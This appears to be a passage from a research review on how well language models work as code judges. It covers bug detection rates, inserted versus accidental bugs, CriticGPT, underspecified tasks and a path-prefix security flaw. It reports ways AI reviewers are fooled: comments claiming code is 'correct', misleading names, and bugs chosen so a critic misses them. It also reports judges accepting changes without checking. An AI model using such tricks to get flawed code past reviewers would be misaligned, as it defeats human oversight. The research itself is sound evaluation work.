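Most of the measurements suggest that judges notice missing code more easily than a stray symbol, though one might expect the opposite. GPT-3.5 caught deleted statements more often than any other kind of mutant. In the explanations that Jin and Chen analyzed, judges named the right category for 81% of missing-logic bugs, but they named a wrong one for 46% of misused operators and 55% of excess-logic bugs. *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection* (2026) reports a similar pattern for accidental bugs. Two small models did best, at around 60% accuracy, on missing or faulty checks for `None`, which Python uses to represent the absence of a value. Their accuracy was only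 17% and 22% on bugs that involve several interacting parts.

This doesn't prove that omissions are easy to catch. Deleting a statement at random can leave an obvious error, such as a variable that is never assigned a value. And if judges tend to describe any bug as missing logic, as in the digit-counting example, their explanations will sometimes match that category even when they haven't found the actual bug.

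A good model has little trouble finding textbook boundary bugs, at least. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) inserted one into each of five Python functions. The bugs included an off-by-one error in splitting a list into pages, a binary search that stops at the wrong point, and a leap-year function that gets century years wrong. Claude reviewed each function five times without a specification and found the bug every time. The experiment included no correct functions, so it didn't measure how often Claude would raise false alarms.

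The results changed when Zietsman chose bugs that only violate a professional convention. One function computes how much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry. The rule is 30 minutes for jets and 45 for piston aircraft, and the buggy version swaps the two numbers. Gemini caught the swap in all five runs. Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Amazon Q missed it in all five, and each time Claude stated the swapped numbers as the official rule. Another function breaks a rule about which medical codes can serve as a main diagnosis. None of the four judges caught it in any run.

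As edits, these bugs are no subtler than an off-by-one error. But a programmer who knows roughly what the code is for can see that a loop stops too early, whereas nothing in the code shows how much fuel a jet needs. A judge has to remember the rule or find it in the specification. In the first version of an earlier experiment, the functions' descriptions stated the conventions, and Zietsman removed those statements because a judge could compare the code with them.

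Small accidental hints can also affect whether a judge catches a bug. A function that assigns natural gas deliveries to the right day originally contained an unused import of Python's tool for calculating time differences. Amazon Q caught the bug in all five runs with the import present, but in only two after it was removed.

### Beyond short functions

Nearly all of the high detection rates come from self-contained functions that fit on a screen. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, used longer programs, with at least 50 lines each and about 250 on average. They started with 1,307 Python and Java programs and inserted off-by-one errors, swapped arithmetic operators, wrong Boolean operators and misplaced return statements. Neither they nor Li and Shin inserted bugs where the code uses the wrong variable.

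The task was also different. The prompt said that the program was faulty and asked for the line responsible, so there was no verdict to get wrong, and a judge that named the line next to the bug got no credit. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, one of the best of the ten models, found the following shares of the faults:

| Inserted bug | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Off-by-one loop range | 44.8% | 83.3% |
| Wrong Boolean operator | 31.9% | 71.1% |
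| Misplaced return | 58.8% | 41.7% |
| Arithmetic operator swapped | 32.9% | 31.7% |

This same model accepted only 2.4% of the buggy HumanEval programs when asked for just a verdict. Naming the exact line is harder than saying that something is wrong, but the newer judges in Farrag's study nearly always identified the change as well when the functions were short, so length probably accounts for part of the drop. Haroon and colleagues also kept only faults that at least one of their ten models could find, which should have made the remaining set easier.

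No kind of bug is consistently the hardest to catch in these results. Off-by-one errors look easy to catch in Java and moderately hard in Python. The Java result may mean little, though, because there were probably only 24 such bugs. All ten models' scores on them are multiples of 1/24.

A bug's position in the program seems to matter a good deal. Haroon and colleagues inserted bugs at random places throughout each program, but of those the models located, 56% were in the first quarter and only 6% in the last. Position may matter less in a ten-line function, where the last quarter is only two or three lines.

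In a more recent test on larger code, Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, planted defects in a working toolkit for analyzing X-ray observations. Automatic checks missed 47 of them. Eight models from five providers then reviewed those 47, along with 69 changes that had no planted defect, and gave a verdict on each. These judges had more information than most, since they saw a written brief and the tests and could read the rest of the toolkit.

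The models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 sound changes. GPT-5.6 Sol was at the top of both ranges, catching 98% of the defects and rejecting 58% of the sound changes. Most of the objections to sound changes pointed to real weaknesses in the tests or code, so the false rejections count less against the judges than their number suggests. Across the eight judges, there were 308 rejections of defective changes, and the judge named the planted defect in 295 of them, according to a model that read the reasons.

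Some of the 47 defects, such as invented data or tests that can't fail, don't resemble the bugs in the other studies. The closest match is a group of 15 that make the program compute a wrong result without failing any test, for instance by confusing degrees with radians or shifting the edges of a histogram by half a bin. GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 15. However, Zhou had based 11 of them on errors that the pipeline's own reviewing model had flagged during earlier work, so this kind of judge was already known to be able to catch such errors.

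## Are inserted bugs easier to find than accidental ones?

Judges miss fewer mechanically inserted bugs than accidental mistakes by language models, even when both kinds of bug are in the same designs. But when people insert bugs by hand and check that a model sometimes misses them, those bugs can be harder to find than ordinary mistakes.

### A benchmark of accidental hardware bugs

RTLReviewBench, Mahmud's hardware benchmark, has both kinds of bug. Its programs are modules of 6 to 134 lines in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Of the 114 buggy modules, 97 have accidental bugs. Qwen2.5-Coder models wrote these 97 while trying to meet a specification, and each one compiles but fails its tests. Zhu and Ranawat (2026) had collected them for a study of repair, *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?*, because they were concerned that artificial mutations might introduce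 their own bias. Engineers inserted the other 17 bugs by hand for a benchmark called ChipBench. Simulation confirmed every label, and the set excludes the six designs whose only fault was in the simulation.

The table shows how many mistakes each of the 12 judges made. Claude Haiku 5.5 appears twice, with and without extended thinking. The last two columns cover 42 designs for which Mahmud had both an accidental bug and a mutant.

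| Judge | Buggy modules accepted, of 114 | Correct modules rejected, of 114 | Accidental bugs missed, of 42 | Mutants missed, of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, thinking | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 3 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
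| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 33 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4 | 44 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3 | 61 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 67 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 47 | 9 | 4 |
| All judges | 59 of 1,368 | 325 of 1,368 | 28 of 504 | 9 of 504 |

Eleven of the twelve judges missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. False rejection rates varied far more, from 1.8% to 58.8%. Llama 3.3 70B made about half of all the false acceptances, and its detection rate was only 32 percentage points above its false rejection rate. (Twelve of the 325 false rejections look justified. They all concern one supposedly correct module that contradicts its specification, and every judge rejected it.)

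When judges rejected a correct module, they had usually misapplied a Verilog rule, invented a timing or reset requirement, or objected to legal syntax. For instance, Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected a multiplier, claiming that shifting a 4-bit number would lose its upper bits. Verilog widens the number to 8 bits in that context, so no bits are lost.

With the standard prompt, judges gave the verdict before the reason, and in 15 answers the reason contradicted the verdict. Gemma 4, for example, accepted a module that was supposed to compute XNOR, then worked out that it computed XOR. Mahmud tried asking for the reason first and telling the judge to trace the logic step by step. The best judges hardly changed, but GPT-4.1's false rejection rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, while its false acceptance rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. Overall, this was still a large improvement for GPT-4.1, because the gap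 between its detection and false rejection rates widened from 39 points to 72.

Asking for the reason before the verdict mattered more than asking for a step-by-step trace. Across the three models that gained most, putting the reason first raised accuracy by 7.9 points on average, and doing both raised it by 13.2. Asking for the trace after the verdict lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. This may help explain why the older judges in Jin and Chen's study did no better with longer prompts, which also asked for the verdict first. Taking a majority vote over five answers from the same model didn't help either, because all five usually agreed.

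Two models graded the judges' explanations for all 1,309 correct rejections, and a third settled disagreements. They found that 94.3% of the explanations named the real defect, or 96.9% without Llama. Farrag's judges did slightly better on inserted bugs in Python, at 99.5%, but they were newer models working in a more familiar language.

A judge can correctly reject a module without finding its bug. In one accidental bug, the specification requires everything to happen on the rising edge of the clock, but the module resets as soon as the reset signal arrives. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 rejected the module, but they cited a legal piece of syntax as the error and never mentioned the reset. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly treated the syntax as legal and accepted the module, which was its only false acceptance.

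### Accidental bugs and mutants in the same designs

The 42 matched designs allow a fairer comparison, because the specification and the correct module are the same for both kinds of bug. The judges missed accidental bugs in 5.6% of verdicts and mutants in 1.8%. They rejected the correct modules about equally often in the two runs, at 22.0% and 20.6%, so they didn't catch more mutants just because they were more inclined to answer "buggy".

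The threefold difference is less certain than it looks. Mahmud reports a p-value below 0.001, but the test treats all 504 verdicts on each kind of bug as independent. There are only 42 bugs of each kind, and a bug that one judge misses is more likely to be missed by another. Ten of the twelve judges missed more accidental bugs than mutants, but eight of those ten did so by only one or two bugs, so a few very hard accidental bugs could have produced most of the pattern. The figures for single judges are also noisy. Given the same 42 correct modules in two runs, o4-mini rejected six in one and three in the other.

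Mahmud suggests that mutants are easier to find because each changes one visible token (a single symbol or word of code), whereas an accidental bug is part of code that a model wrote to look right. Results from the full set of 50 mutants offer some support for this. Judges missed mutants that swap the two branches of a conditional in 6 of 120 verdicts (5.0%), and other mutants in 4 of 480 (0.8%). Swapping branches leaves no odd symbol, since every part of the code still belongs in the module. But only ten mutants were of this type, and one of them might account for all six misses.

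The evidence is mixed on whether a model's faulty code is especially convincing. If it is, showing it to another model should somewhat hurt that model's performance. Zhu and Ranawat asked six models for a working module, giving them either the specification alone or the specification and one of the accidental failures. Three models did worse when shown the faulty module. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest drop, from a 70.0% success rate to 51.6%. The other three did better with the faulty module, including GPT-4.1, whose success rate rose from 38.0% to 46.5%.

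Memorization, already a concern with the Python benchmarks, could also explain the difference. All 42 designs come from VerilogEval, a public benchmark, and each mutant is a copy of one of its correct modules with a single change. The accidental bugs are in modules that another model wrote from scratch, so remembering the originals would help less with those. Inserting mutants into correct modules written by a model could help separate the explanations. If judges missed more of these mutants, the likely reason would be the surrounding code or its unfamiliarity rather than the type of edit.

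### Detectors trained on inserted bugs

Earlier research found a much larger gap, though in models trained specifically on inserted bugs. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) trained CuBERT, a language model for code, to recognize functions that use the wrong variable, using bugs that a tool had inserted at random. The detector was almost perfect on new bugs inserted the same way. On real wrong-variable bugs from GitHub, precision fell by 7% and recall by 56%. The researchers then added a large amount of bug-free code, because bugs are rare in practice, and precision dropped to 3%.

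This result counts against part of Mahmud's explanation. Both the inserted and the real bugs used the wrong variable, so the size of the edit can't explain the fall in recall. The choice of variable probably matters more. A random replacement often looks out of place, but a programmer is more likely to confuse two variables with similar names or roles.

To address this, the researchers trained the model again on a few hundred real bugs mixed with a lot of correct code. The table shows the results on real code. The false rejection rates are calculated from the other two columns and the number of functions in the test set.

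| Bug and training | Real bugs detected | Sound functions rejected | Rejections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable, inserted bugs only | 35.4% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Wrong variable, inserted then real bugs | 13.7% | 0.04% | 64.8% |
| Wrong operator, inserted bugs only | 49.1% | 5.4% | 9.7% |
| Wrong operator, inserted then real bugs | 44.0% | 0.5% | 52.3% |

The second round made the detectors far more precise, mainly by cutting false rejections. It also eliminated more than half of the wrong-variable detections. The inserted bugs were still useful, because a detector trained only on the real data never flagged a wrong variable.

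A general-purpose judge has been trained on much more than random mutations, so it should do better on real bugs. The gap of about four percentage points on the matched hardware designs is consistent with this.

Comparisons that don't control for the program can make the gap look enormous. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested models as code reviewers on 100 mechanically inserted bugs and 50 real bug fixes. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score of 0.847 on the inserted bugs and 0.066 on the real ones. But the typical change was 5 lines long for the inserted bugs and 117 for the real ones. The labels for the real bugs also came automatically from the lines each fix touched, some of which may have had nothing to do with the bug.

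Size also complicates the comparison in *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025), which used the same model to produce both kinds of bug. A coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 was told either to break a codebase deliberately or to add a feature, and the result was kept if at least one test failed. GPT-5 repaired 67.8% of the deliberate bugs and 53.4% of the accidental ones. GPT-4o did better on the accidental bugs, repairing 18.5% of them against 13.4% of the deliberate ones. The accidental changes were about ten times as long on average, and repairing a bug is a different task from noticing it, so these results are weak evidence about which kind is easier to detect.

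### Bugs inserted to get past a critic

In OpenAI's work on CriticGPT, by contrast, the inserted bugs were harder to find than the accidental ones. CriticGPT is a model from the GPT-4 family trained to comment on problems in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as though they had caught it in review. The contractors also had to run a critic three times and check that it missed the bug at least once. OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably harder for both the critics and the researchers to find.

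The accidental bugs in the study were ChatGPT's own mistakes, taken from cases where a person had given the code a low rating and pointed out a clear problem. Human reviewers were more likely to write a comprehensive critique, one that included every clear and severe problem, for this code than for code with inserted bugs. The inserted bugs were harder for people to spot and more severe on average. McAleese and colleagues note that someone had already caught every one of the accidental bugs.

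The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, and could run the code and look things up. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. The researchers attribute this mostly to the reviewers making fewer comments, and to a lesser extent to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They believe some people could outperform the models.

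CriticGPT's advantage was smaller on accidental bugs. On code with inserted bugs, raters who didn't know who wrote each critique preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On code with accidental bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. These figures measure the overall quality of a critique, so they are not detection rates.

Part of the difference may come from CriticGPT's training, which used mostly inserted bugs. One version learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. But in automated evaluations, critics trained without any inserted bugs did much worse on both inserted and accidental bugs. The researchers suspect that raters judge critiques less consistently when they have no known bug to look for.

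The study reports no false rejection rate, because the code in both test sets was known to be buggy. The closest equivalent is how often a critique included an invented bug or a trivial complaint. Models did this much more often than people, and the models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, as well as a false one.

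OpenAI could adjust this balance without retraining the model. For each piece of code, a search produced 28 critiques and selected the one with the highest score

$$s = r + \lambda h,$$

where $r$ is the quality rating predicted by a separate model, $h$ is the number of passages that the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ is a chosen weight. A larger $\lambda$ favors longer critiques, which catch more bugs and make more false claims. The researchers didn't know which setting would be best in practice. People who started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them did better than either alone in one respect: their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints.

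### Selection matters more than origin

How hard a bug is to find seems to depend more on how it was selected for the evaluation than on whether someone inserted it. Mahmud's mutants only had to compile and fail a test, while OpenAI asked its contractors to keep trying until a critic missed their bug.

Accidental bugs can be very hard to find too, if researchers look for hard ones. In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues sampled ChatGPT solutions to difficult programming-contest problems until they had one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running either. Comments from an early critic model gave them no significant help, because the model couldn't spot the bugs.

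The hardware benchmark shows the same effect for a single judge. Mahmud selected the 22 pairs on which at least half of the judges made a mistake. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 4 of the 22 buggy modules in these pairs and rejected 1 of the 22 correct ones. It accepted no other buggy modules in the benchmark, so its false acceptance rate is 3.5% on the full set and 18.2% on the hard one. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) used another demanding filter, keeping only bugs that survive visible tests. Eight readings by a model flagged 30.0% of these buggy programs and 16.0% of correct ones.

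Tools can also select bugs for difficulty or realism. *RXSynth* (2026) describes BugFarm, which inserts bugs in places chosen to make them hard to detect. It also cites work by Alrashedy and colleagues in which a small set of inserted bugs, selected for their similarity to real ones, was better for training than a larger unselected set.

Collections of real bugs are also selective, because they include only bugs that someone found. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that coding agents report with those that maintainers fix. The bugs maintainers fixed were more likely to cause a visible failure or contradict the documentation, and 10.8% of them required a specific environment, compared with 4.7% of the agents'. The agents found more logical errors that make a program subtly wrong. A benchmark built from past fixes will probably contain too few such errors.

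## Why does plausible-looking code pass review?

Code has usually passed some tests by the time it reaches a reviewer, so any remaining bugs are ones that the obvious checks missed. Judges miss most of these bugs too. The best-supported explanation is that many specifications don't define what the program should do on the inputs where it fails. Cursory reading also lets some bugs through. Missing code and misleading names or comments may also contribute, but the evidence for them is weaker.

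### Bugs that survive the visible tests

Dong tested judges on bugs of this kind using HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many tests to the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given the specification and original tests for each of 540 problems and wrote two solutions to each. Of the 1,080 programs, 910 passed every test, 60 failed an original test, and 110 passed the original tests but failed at least one of the extra tests, which the model hadn't seen. Dong used these 110 as the buggy programs and a random 150 of the 910 as the correct ones.

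The main judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, read the specification, the visible tests and the program, then listed any problems. It graded each problem as a blocker or advice, and a program counted as rejected only if the judge listed at least one blocker. In a single reading, it rejected 10.7% of the buggy programs.

Dong repeated the reading eight times and calculated the union recall, which is the share of buggy programs that at least one reading rejects. Suppose a judge reads five buggy programs, A to E, three times:

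| Reading | Programs rejected |
|---|---|
| First | A |
| Second | A, B |
| Third | C |

One reading rejects one or two of the five programs, or 26.7% on average. Two readings reject two or three programs between them, depending on which two they are, for an average of 46.7%. All three readings together reject A, B and C, so the union recall is 60%. The gain from the last reading has a simple formula. If there are $n$ programs and $K$ readings, and exactly $s$ programs drew a single rejection, then

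$$\text{gain from the last reading} = \frac{s}{Kn}.$$

In the example, B and C were each rejected once, so the gain is 2/(3 × 5), or 13.3 percentage points. In Dong's data, 17 of the 110 programs were rejected in just one of the eight readings. The eighth reading added 17/(8 × 110), or 1.9 points, so the total was still rising slowly when the readings stopped.

Over eight readings, the judge caught 30.0% of the bugs. If it had had the same 10.7% chance of catching each bug on every reading, it would have caught about 60%. It must have caught some bugs repeatedly while having almost no chance of catching others.

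Repeated reading also raises the false rejection rate, because one mistaken reading is enough to reject a correct program. The next table shows both rates for several judges and rules.

| Judge and rule | Buggy programs rejected | Correct programs rejected | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, one reading | 10.7% | about 4.5% | about 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 14.0 |
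| GPT-6 Astra, four readings | 32.7% | 10.7% | 22.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight readings | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.3 |
| Three models, twenty readings in all | 48.2% | 36.0% | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings, any finding counts | 34.5% | 19.3% | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight readings, any finding counts | 59.1% | 34.0% | 25.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks useless under the strict rule and best of all under the lenient one. It evidently raised objections to many buggy programs without considering them serious enough to block. Whether those objections described the real bugs is unknown. (Its settings also made its answers nearly identical each time, so it gained little from being asked eight times.)

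The low detection rates in the table apply to a narrow and difficult set of bugs. One model wrote all the programs, the 110 buggy ones come from only 56 problems, and a visible test had already caught the easier bugs. In a separate experiment, the same kind of judge, with eight readings, rejected 90 of 92 programs with inserted bugs and 11 of the 92 originals. Those programs came from different problems, so easier tasks may explain part of the difference, but the result fits the earlier finding that judges miss fewer inserted bugs than accidental ones.

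Dong also kept the full text of one reading, in which the judge reported a problem in 9 of the 110 buggy programs. Two models graded that text, and by their grades it described the actual failure for five to seven of the nine.

### Looking beyond the tests

A judge that sees the tests may check mostly what the tests already check. Dong tested this by adding one instruction to look for whatever the visible tests don't cover. In a single reading, the judge then rejected 25 of 56 buggy programs, up from 10, but it also rejected seven more of the 56 correct programs.

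The instruction had a similar effect over eight readings of the full set. Detection rose from 30.0% to 60.9%, but the share of correct programs the judge rejected also rose, from 16.0% to 36.7%. The gap between the two rates widened by about 10 points, so the extra rejections weren't random. It is unclear whether the extra criticism improved the code. After one round of revision, programs reviewed with the instruction passed the hidden tests 5.4 percentage points more often than those reviewed without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

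Some judges do little checking. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 changes that coding agents had made to Django, a large Python framework for building websites. Every change had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but after stricter tests and a later check of the labels, 55 were labeled wrong and 35 correct. The judges could run code and write their own tests, and each reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers.

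| Judge | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Wrong changes accepted, high effort | Correct changes rejected, low effort | Correct changes rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 6% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 6% | 11% |

More effort helped all three models, with little or no rise in false rejections. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 changes without any recorded reasoning, and six of those were wrong. Whenever any of the models recorded no reasoning, it accepted the change. Even at high effort, the judges accepted about half of the wrong changes, so lack of effort explains only part of the problem.

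Familiarity with the code may be another reason wrong changes pass review. Django is public, and Opus could reproduce many of the official fixes from memory. Shen and colleagues had a model identify the reviews in which Opus relied on its memory of the fix. Opus accepted 34 of 48 wrong changes (71%) in those reviews, compared with 54 of 117 (46%) in the others. Remembering a fix might make a similar-looking change seem right, but the changes in the first group may just have been harder to judge.

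### When the specification leaves the answer open

One MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Given a list containing "a", 3 and 5.5, the program Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes would return 5.5, but the tests expect 3 because only whole numbers are supposed to count. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, point out that the description never mentions this rule. A judge that compares the program with its description has no reason to reject it.

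Many of the bugs that Dong's judges missed seem to be of this type. Across twenty readings in total, three models never rejected 57 of the 110 buggy programs. For 44 of those 57, two models both judged that the specification's wording doesn't determine the output that the hidden tests require. There were only two cases where the specification did determine the output and the visible tests simply didn't include the relevant input.

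These ratings deserve some suspicion. The two models made them after the results were known, and neither was neutral. One was the AI agent that had designed and run the study, and the other, GPT-6 Astra, was among the judges that had missed the bugs. An earlier classification had also given nearly the opposite answer, attributing 46 of the 57 misses to inputs that the visible tests didn't try. In that classification, the question about the tests came before the question of whether the specification determined the correct output. This order could explain the reversal, since a program can fail on an untested input whose correct output is also unclear, but the definitions and raters also changed.

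A study unrelated to judges provides some independent support. For that study, Richter and Papadakis had identified twelve MBPP tasks as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Eleven of those tasks appear among Dong's buggy programs, and the two raters had already labeled nine of the eleven as unsettled.

A third model, which wasn't one of the three judges, later rated all 110 programs using a somewhat different question. It rated the specification as unsettled for 38 of the 57 programs that the judges never rejected and for 23 of the 53 that they did. The judges therefore missed 62% of the bugs in programs with an unsettled specification and 39% of the others. An unclear specification makes a miss more likely, but it doesn't explain every miss. The third model's ratings are also noisy. When it rated eleven of the programs twice, it gave the same answer both times for only seven.

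Dong also tried changing the specifications. For 32 of the 44 unsettled programs, Dong gave a model the inputs that caused the failure, but not the correct outputs, and had it add a rule to the specification to cover them. A judge then read each program four times with each of three specifications: the original, the clarified one, and the original with an unrelated addition of the same length. It correctly described the bug in 9 of the 32 programs with the clarified specification and in none with either of the others.

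The model had to guess the missing rule, and for 23 of the 32 programs its guess contradicted the hidden tests. The judge described none of the bugs in those 23 programs and all of the bugs in the other nine, so a clearer specification seems to help when the added rule is right. But the nine successes come from only five problems, and a test that accounts for this gives a p-value of 0.06. Even when told exactly which inputs were in dispute, a capable model usually couldn't work out what the program was meant to do with them.

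A small change in a task's wording can determine whether a model writes correct code. *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (2024) describes a task that asks whether two words have the same characters. A model wrote a program that compared how often each character appeared, so it would treat "aab" and "ab" as different. When the researchers changed the wording to "the same set of unique characters", the model's new program passed every test.

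Asking a model again, or asking a different one, may not reveal that a task is unclear. Richter and Papadakis had three models each write ten solutions to every task. On 10% to 16% of MBPP tasks, depending on the model, all ten programs behaved identically on the test inputs and all ten were wrong. This happened on 23% to 55% of the tasks when they had been deliberately rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. These models were writing code, not judging it, but a judge that interprets a task the same way as the code's author will presumably miss the error, however often it reads the program.

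The Django study has the same problem on a larger scale. A model compared the original bug reports with the behavior that the stricter tests check. Of the 55 wrong changes, it judged that the report clearly required this behavior for only 6, didn't require it for 32, and was unclear for 14. (The other three failed no test and had been relabeled by hand.) All three judges accepted the fewest wrong changes where the report did require the behavior. When Shen and colleagues excluded the 32 changes where it didn't, high effort still looked better than low effort, but the difference was no longer statistically reliable.

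Judges may accept a program that matches its specification but fails the hidden tests. Whether this is a mistake is debatable. The user may well have wanted something else, in which case the program will fail them, but the judge was asked to compare the program with its specification. A false acceptance rate that includes these cases partly measures how well the hidden tests match the written task.

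### Missing code

The missing ownership check in `largest_payment` left no suspicious line in the code, so a judge could notice it only by checking the code against the specification. If the specification hadn't mentioned ownership, the program would have met the specification and still shown Alice's payments to Bob.

Real omissions can be much less obvious. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a coding agent's change that didn't account for Python treating 1 and `True` as equal. The code failed the official test, but a reviewer would have to know about this quirk to notice anything missing. The paper also includes 34 more omissions, each created by deleting a known piece from a correct change. Some of these deletions removed one branch of the logic, and the rest of the code still ran.

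It isn't clear that omissions are harder to catch than other bugs when the specification mentions the missing behavior. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) attributed 37% of false acceptances to wrong behavior that the judge missed. One example is a function that never checked for null (absent) values, although its description explicitly required it. But that category covers every kind of overlooked bug, so the 37% doesn't measure omissions specifically. In the tests on short functions, GPT-3.5 even caught deleted statements more often than altered symbols. Omissions are probably a serious problem mainly when the specification doesn't mention the missing behavior either.

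### Names, comments and clutter

Names and comments describe what code is supposed to do, and a judge that trusts them may not check what the code does. Haroon and colleagues tested this by asking ten models to find the line containing an inserted fault in their Python and Java programs. Whenever a model found the fault, they changed the program in ways that don't affect its behavior and asked the same model again. In 78% of these cases, the model no longer found the fault.

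One program places queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. The inserted fault made a loop stop one row early, so the program missed some attacks along a diagonal. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found the fault. The researchers then renamed the main function to `howManyQueens` and the variable `board` to `final_result`, and added a comment that the function checks how many queens are on the board. This time the model blamed an unrelated line that adds an entry to the list of results.

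| Change to the faulty program | Faults found again |
|---|---|
| Misleading variable names | 29.0% |
| Misleading comments | 25.6% |
| Dead code, which never runs or has no effect | 20.4% |

These figures probably exaggerate how much the models were misled. Changing the order of the functions in a Java program introduces no false information, yet it reduced accuracy by 83%, more than misleading names or comments did. The first change to a program also appears to have reduced detection far more than the next seven combined. With one change to a Python program, the models found 42.9% of the faults again, and with eight changes they still found 29.3%.

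This pattern could arise if many of the original successes were partly luck. The researchers kept only the faults that a model had found once, and it would probably have missed some of those on a second attempt at the same program. Without that second attempt as a control, it is hard to tell how much of the 78% the changes caused. Several of the ten models were also small, and all were told that the program was faulty, so the results don't show how often a misleading name would lead a judge to accept a bug.

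Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, measured verdicts directly. They collected correct and incorrect answers to beginner-level contest problems, removed all comments, and then added something superficial to each program. The table gives the Python results for two older judges.

| Judge and change | Incorrect programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Difference between detection and false rejection, in points |
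|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no change | 36.9% | 15.3% | 47.8 |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 49.0% | 7.8% | 43.2 |
| Variables renamed with random letters | 44.6% | 12.7% | 42.7 |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 17.5% | 39.5% | 43.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no change | 19.3% | 35.8% | 44.9 |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 34.7% | 17.2% | 48.1 |
| Variables renamed with random letters | 31.0% | 27.0% | 42.0 |
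| Comments describing the wrong task | 14.5% | 51.3% | 34.2 |

A comment claiming the code was correct made both judges accept many more bugs. It also made them reject fewer correct programs, so it mostly made them more likely to accept any program and hardly changed their ability to tell correct code from buggy code. Random variable names had a similar but smaller effect, perhaps because a judge can check the code against a meaningful name like `total`. Comments that described the wrong task led to more rejections, so a misleading comment doesn't always help a bug get through. Asking the judges to write test cases before giving a verdict didn't remove these biases. Both models are now several generations old, and newer ones may be less affected.

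A judge might also hold information about correctness that never reaches its verdict. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in four small open models. They examined the models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes while processing text, and used the average difference between the states for correct and incorrect programs to score new ones. The task was to pick the correct program out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On BigCodeBench, a collection of tasks that use common software libraries, the best version of the method chose correctly 71% to 77% of the time. When the researchers derived the score from MBPP+ programs instead, accuracy for three of the models fell to between 36% and 41%.

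The method may pick up style along with correctness, since correct and incorrect programs differ in both. The researchers tried to rule this out by using pairs that differed only in an inserted bug. On BigCodeBench, the resulting score separated new pairs of the same kind very well, but it didn't carry over to choosing among programs that models had written themselves. The signal inside these models seems to depend heavily on the kind of code and bug it came from. Similarly, the detectors trained on inserted bugs missed most real ones.

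## Do judges notice security flaws in code that works?

A program with a security flaw can give the right output in normal use and go wrong only when someone chooses an input to break it. Ordinary tests rarely include such an input because they check what a program should do, not what it should refuse to do. Many specifications also leave out what the program should refuse to do.

### A path that starts with the right letters

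In their paper on CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues print a good example. The task asks for a Python function that opens a file but allows no access to files outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's full path starts with the directory's name, as this function does:

```python
def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
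        raise PermissionError
    return open(full)
```

The call to `abspath` works out the full path and removes any `..`, which means "go up one directory". The function therefore stops the attack that most programmers would try first. But `startswith` compares characters, not directories, so it also accepts a path in a different directory whose name begins with the same characters.

| Path requested | Prefix check | Should happen |
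|---|---|---|
| `/safedir/notes.txt` | opens | opens |
| `/etc/passwd` | refuses | refuses |
| `/safedir/../etc/passwd` | refuses | refuses |
| `/safedir_old/keys.txt` | opens | refuses |
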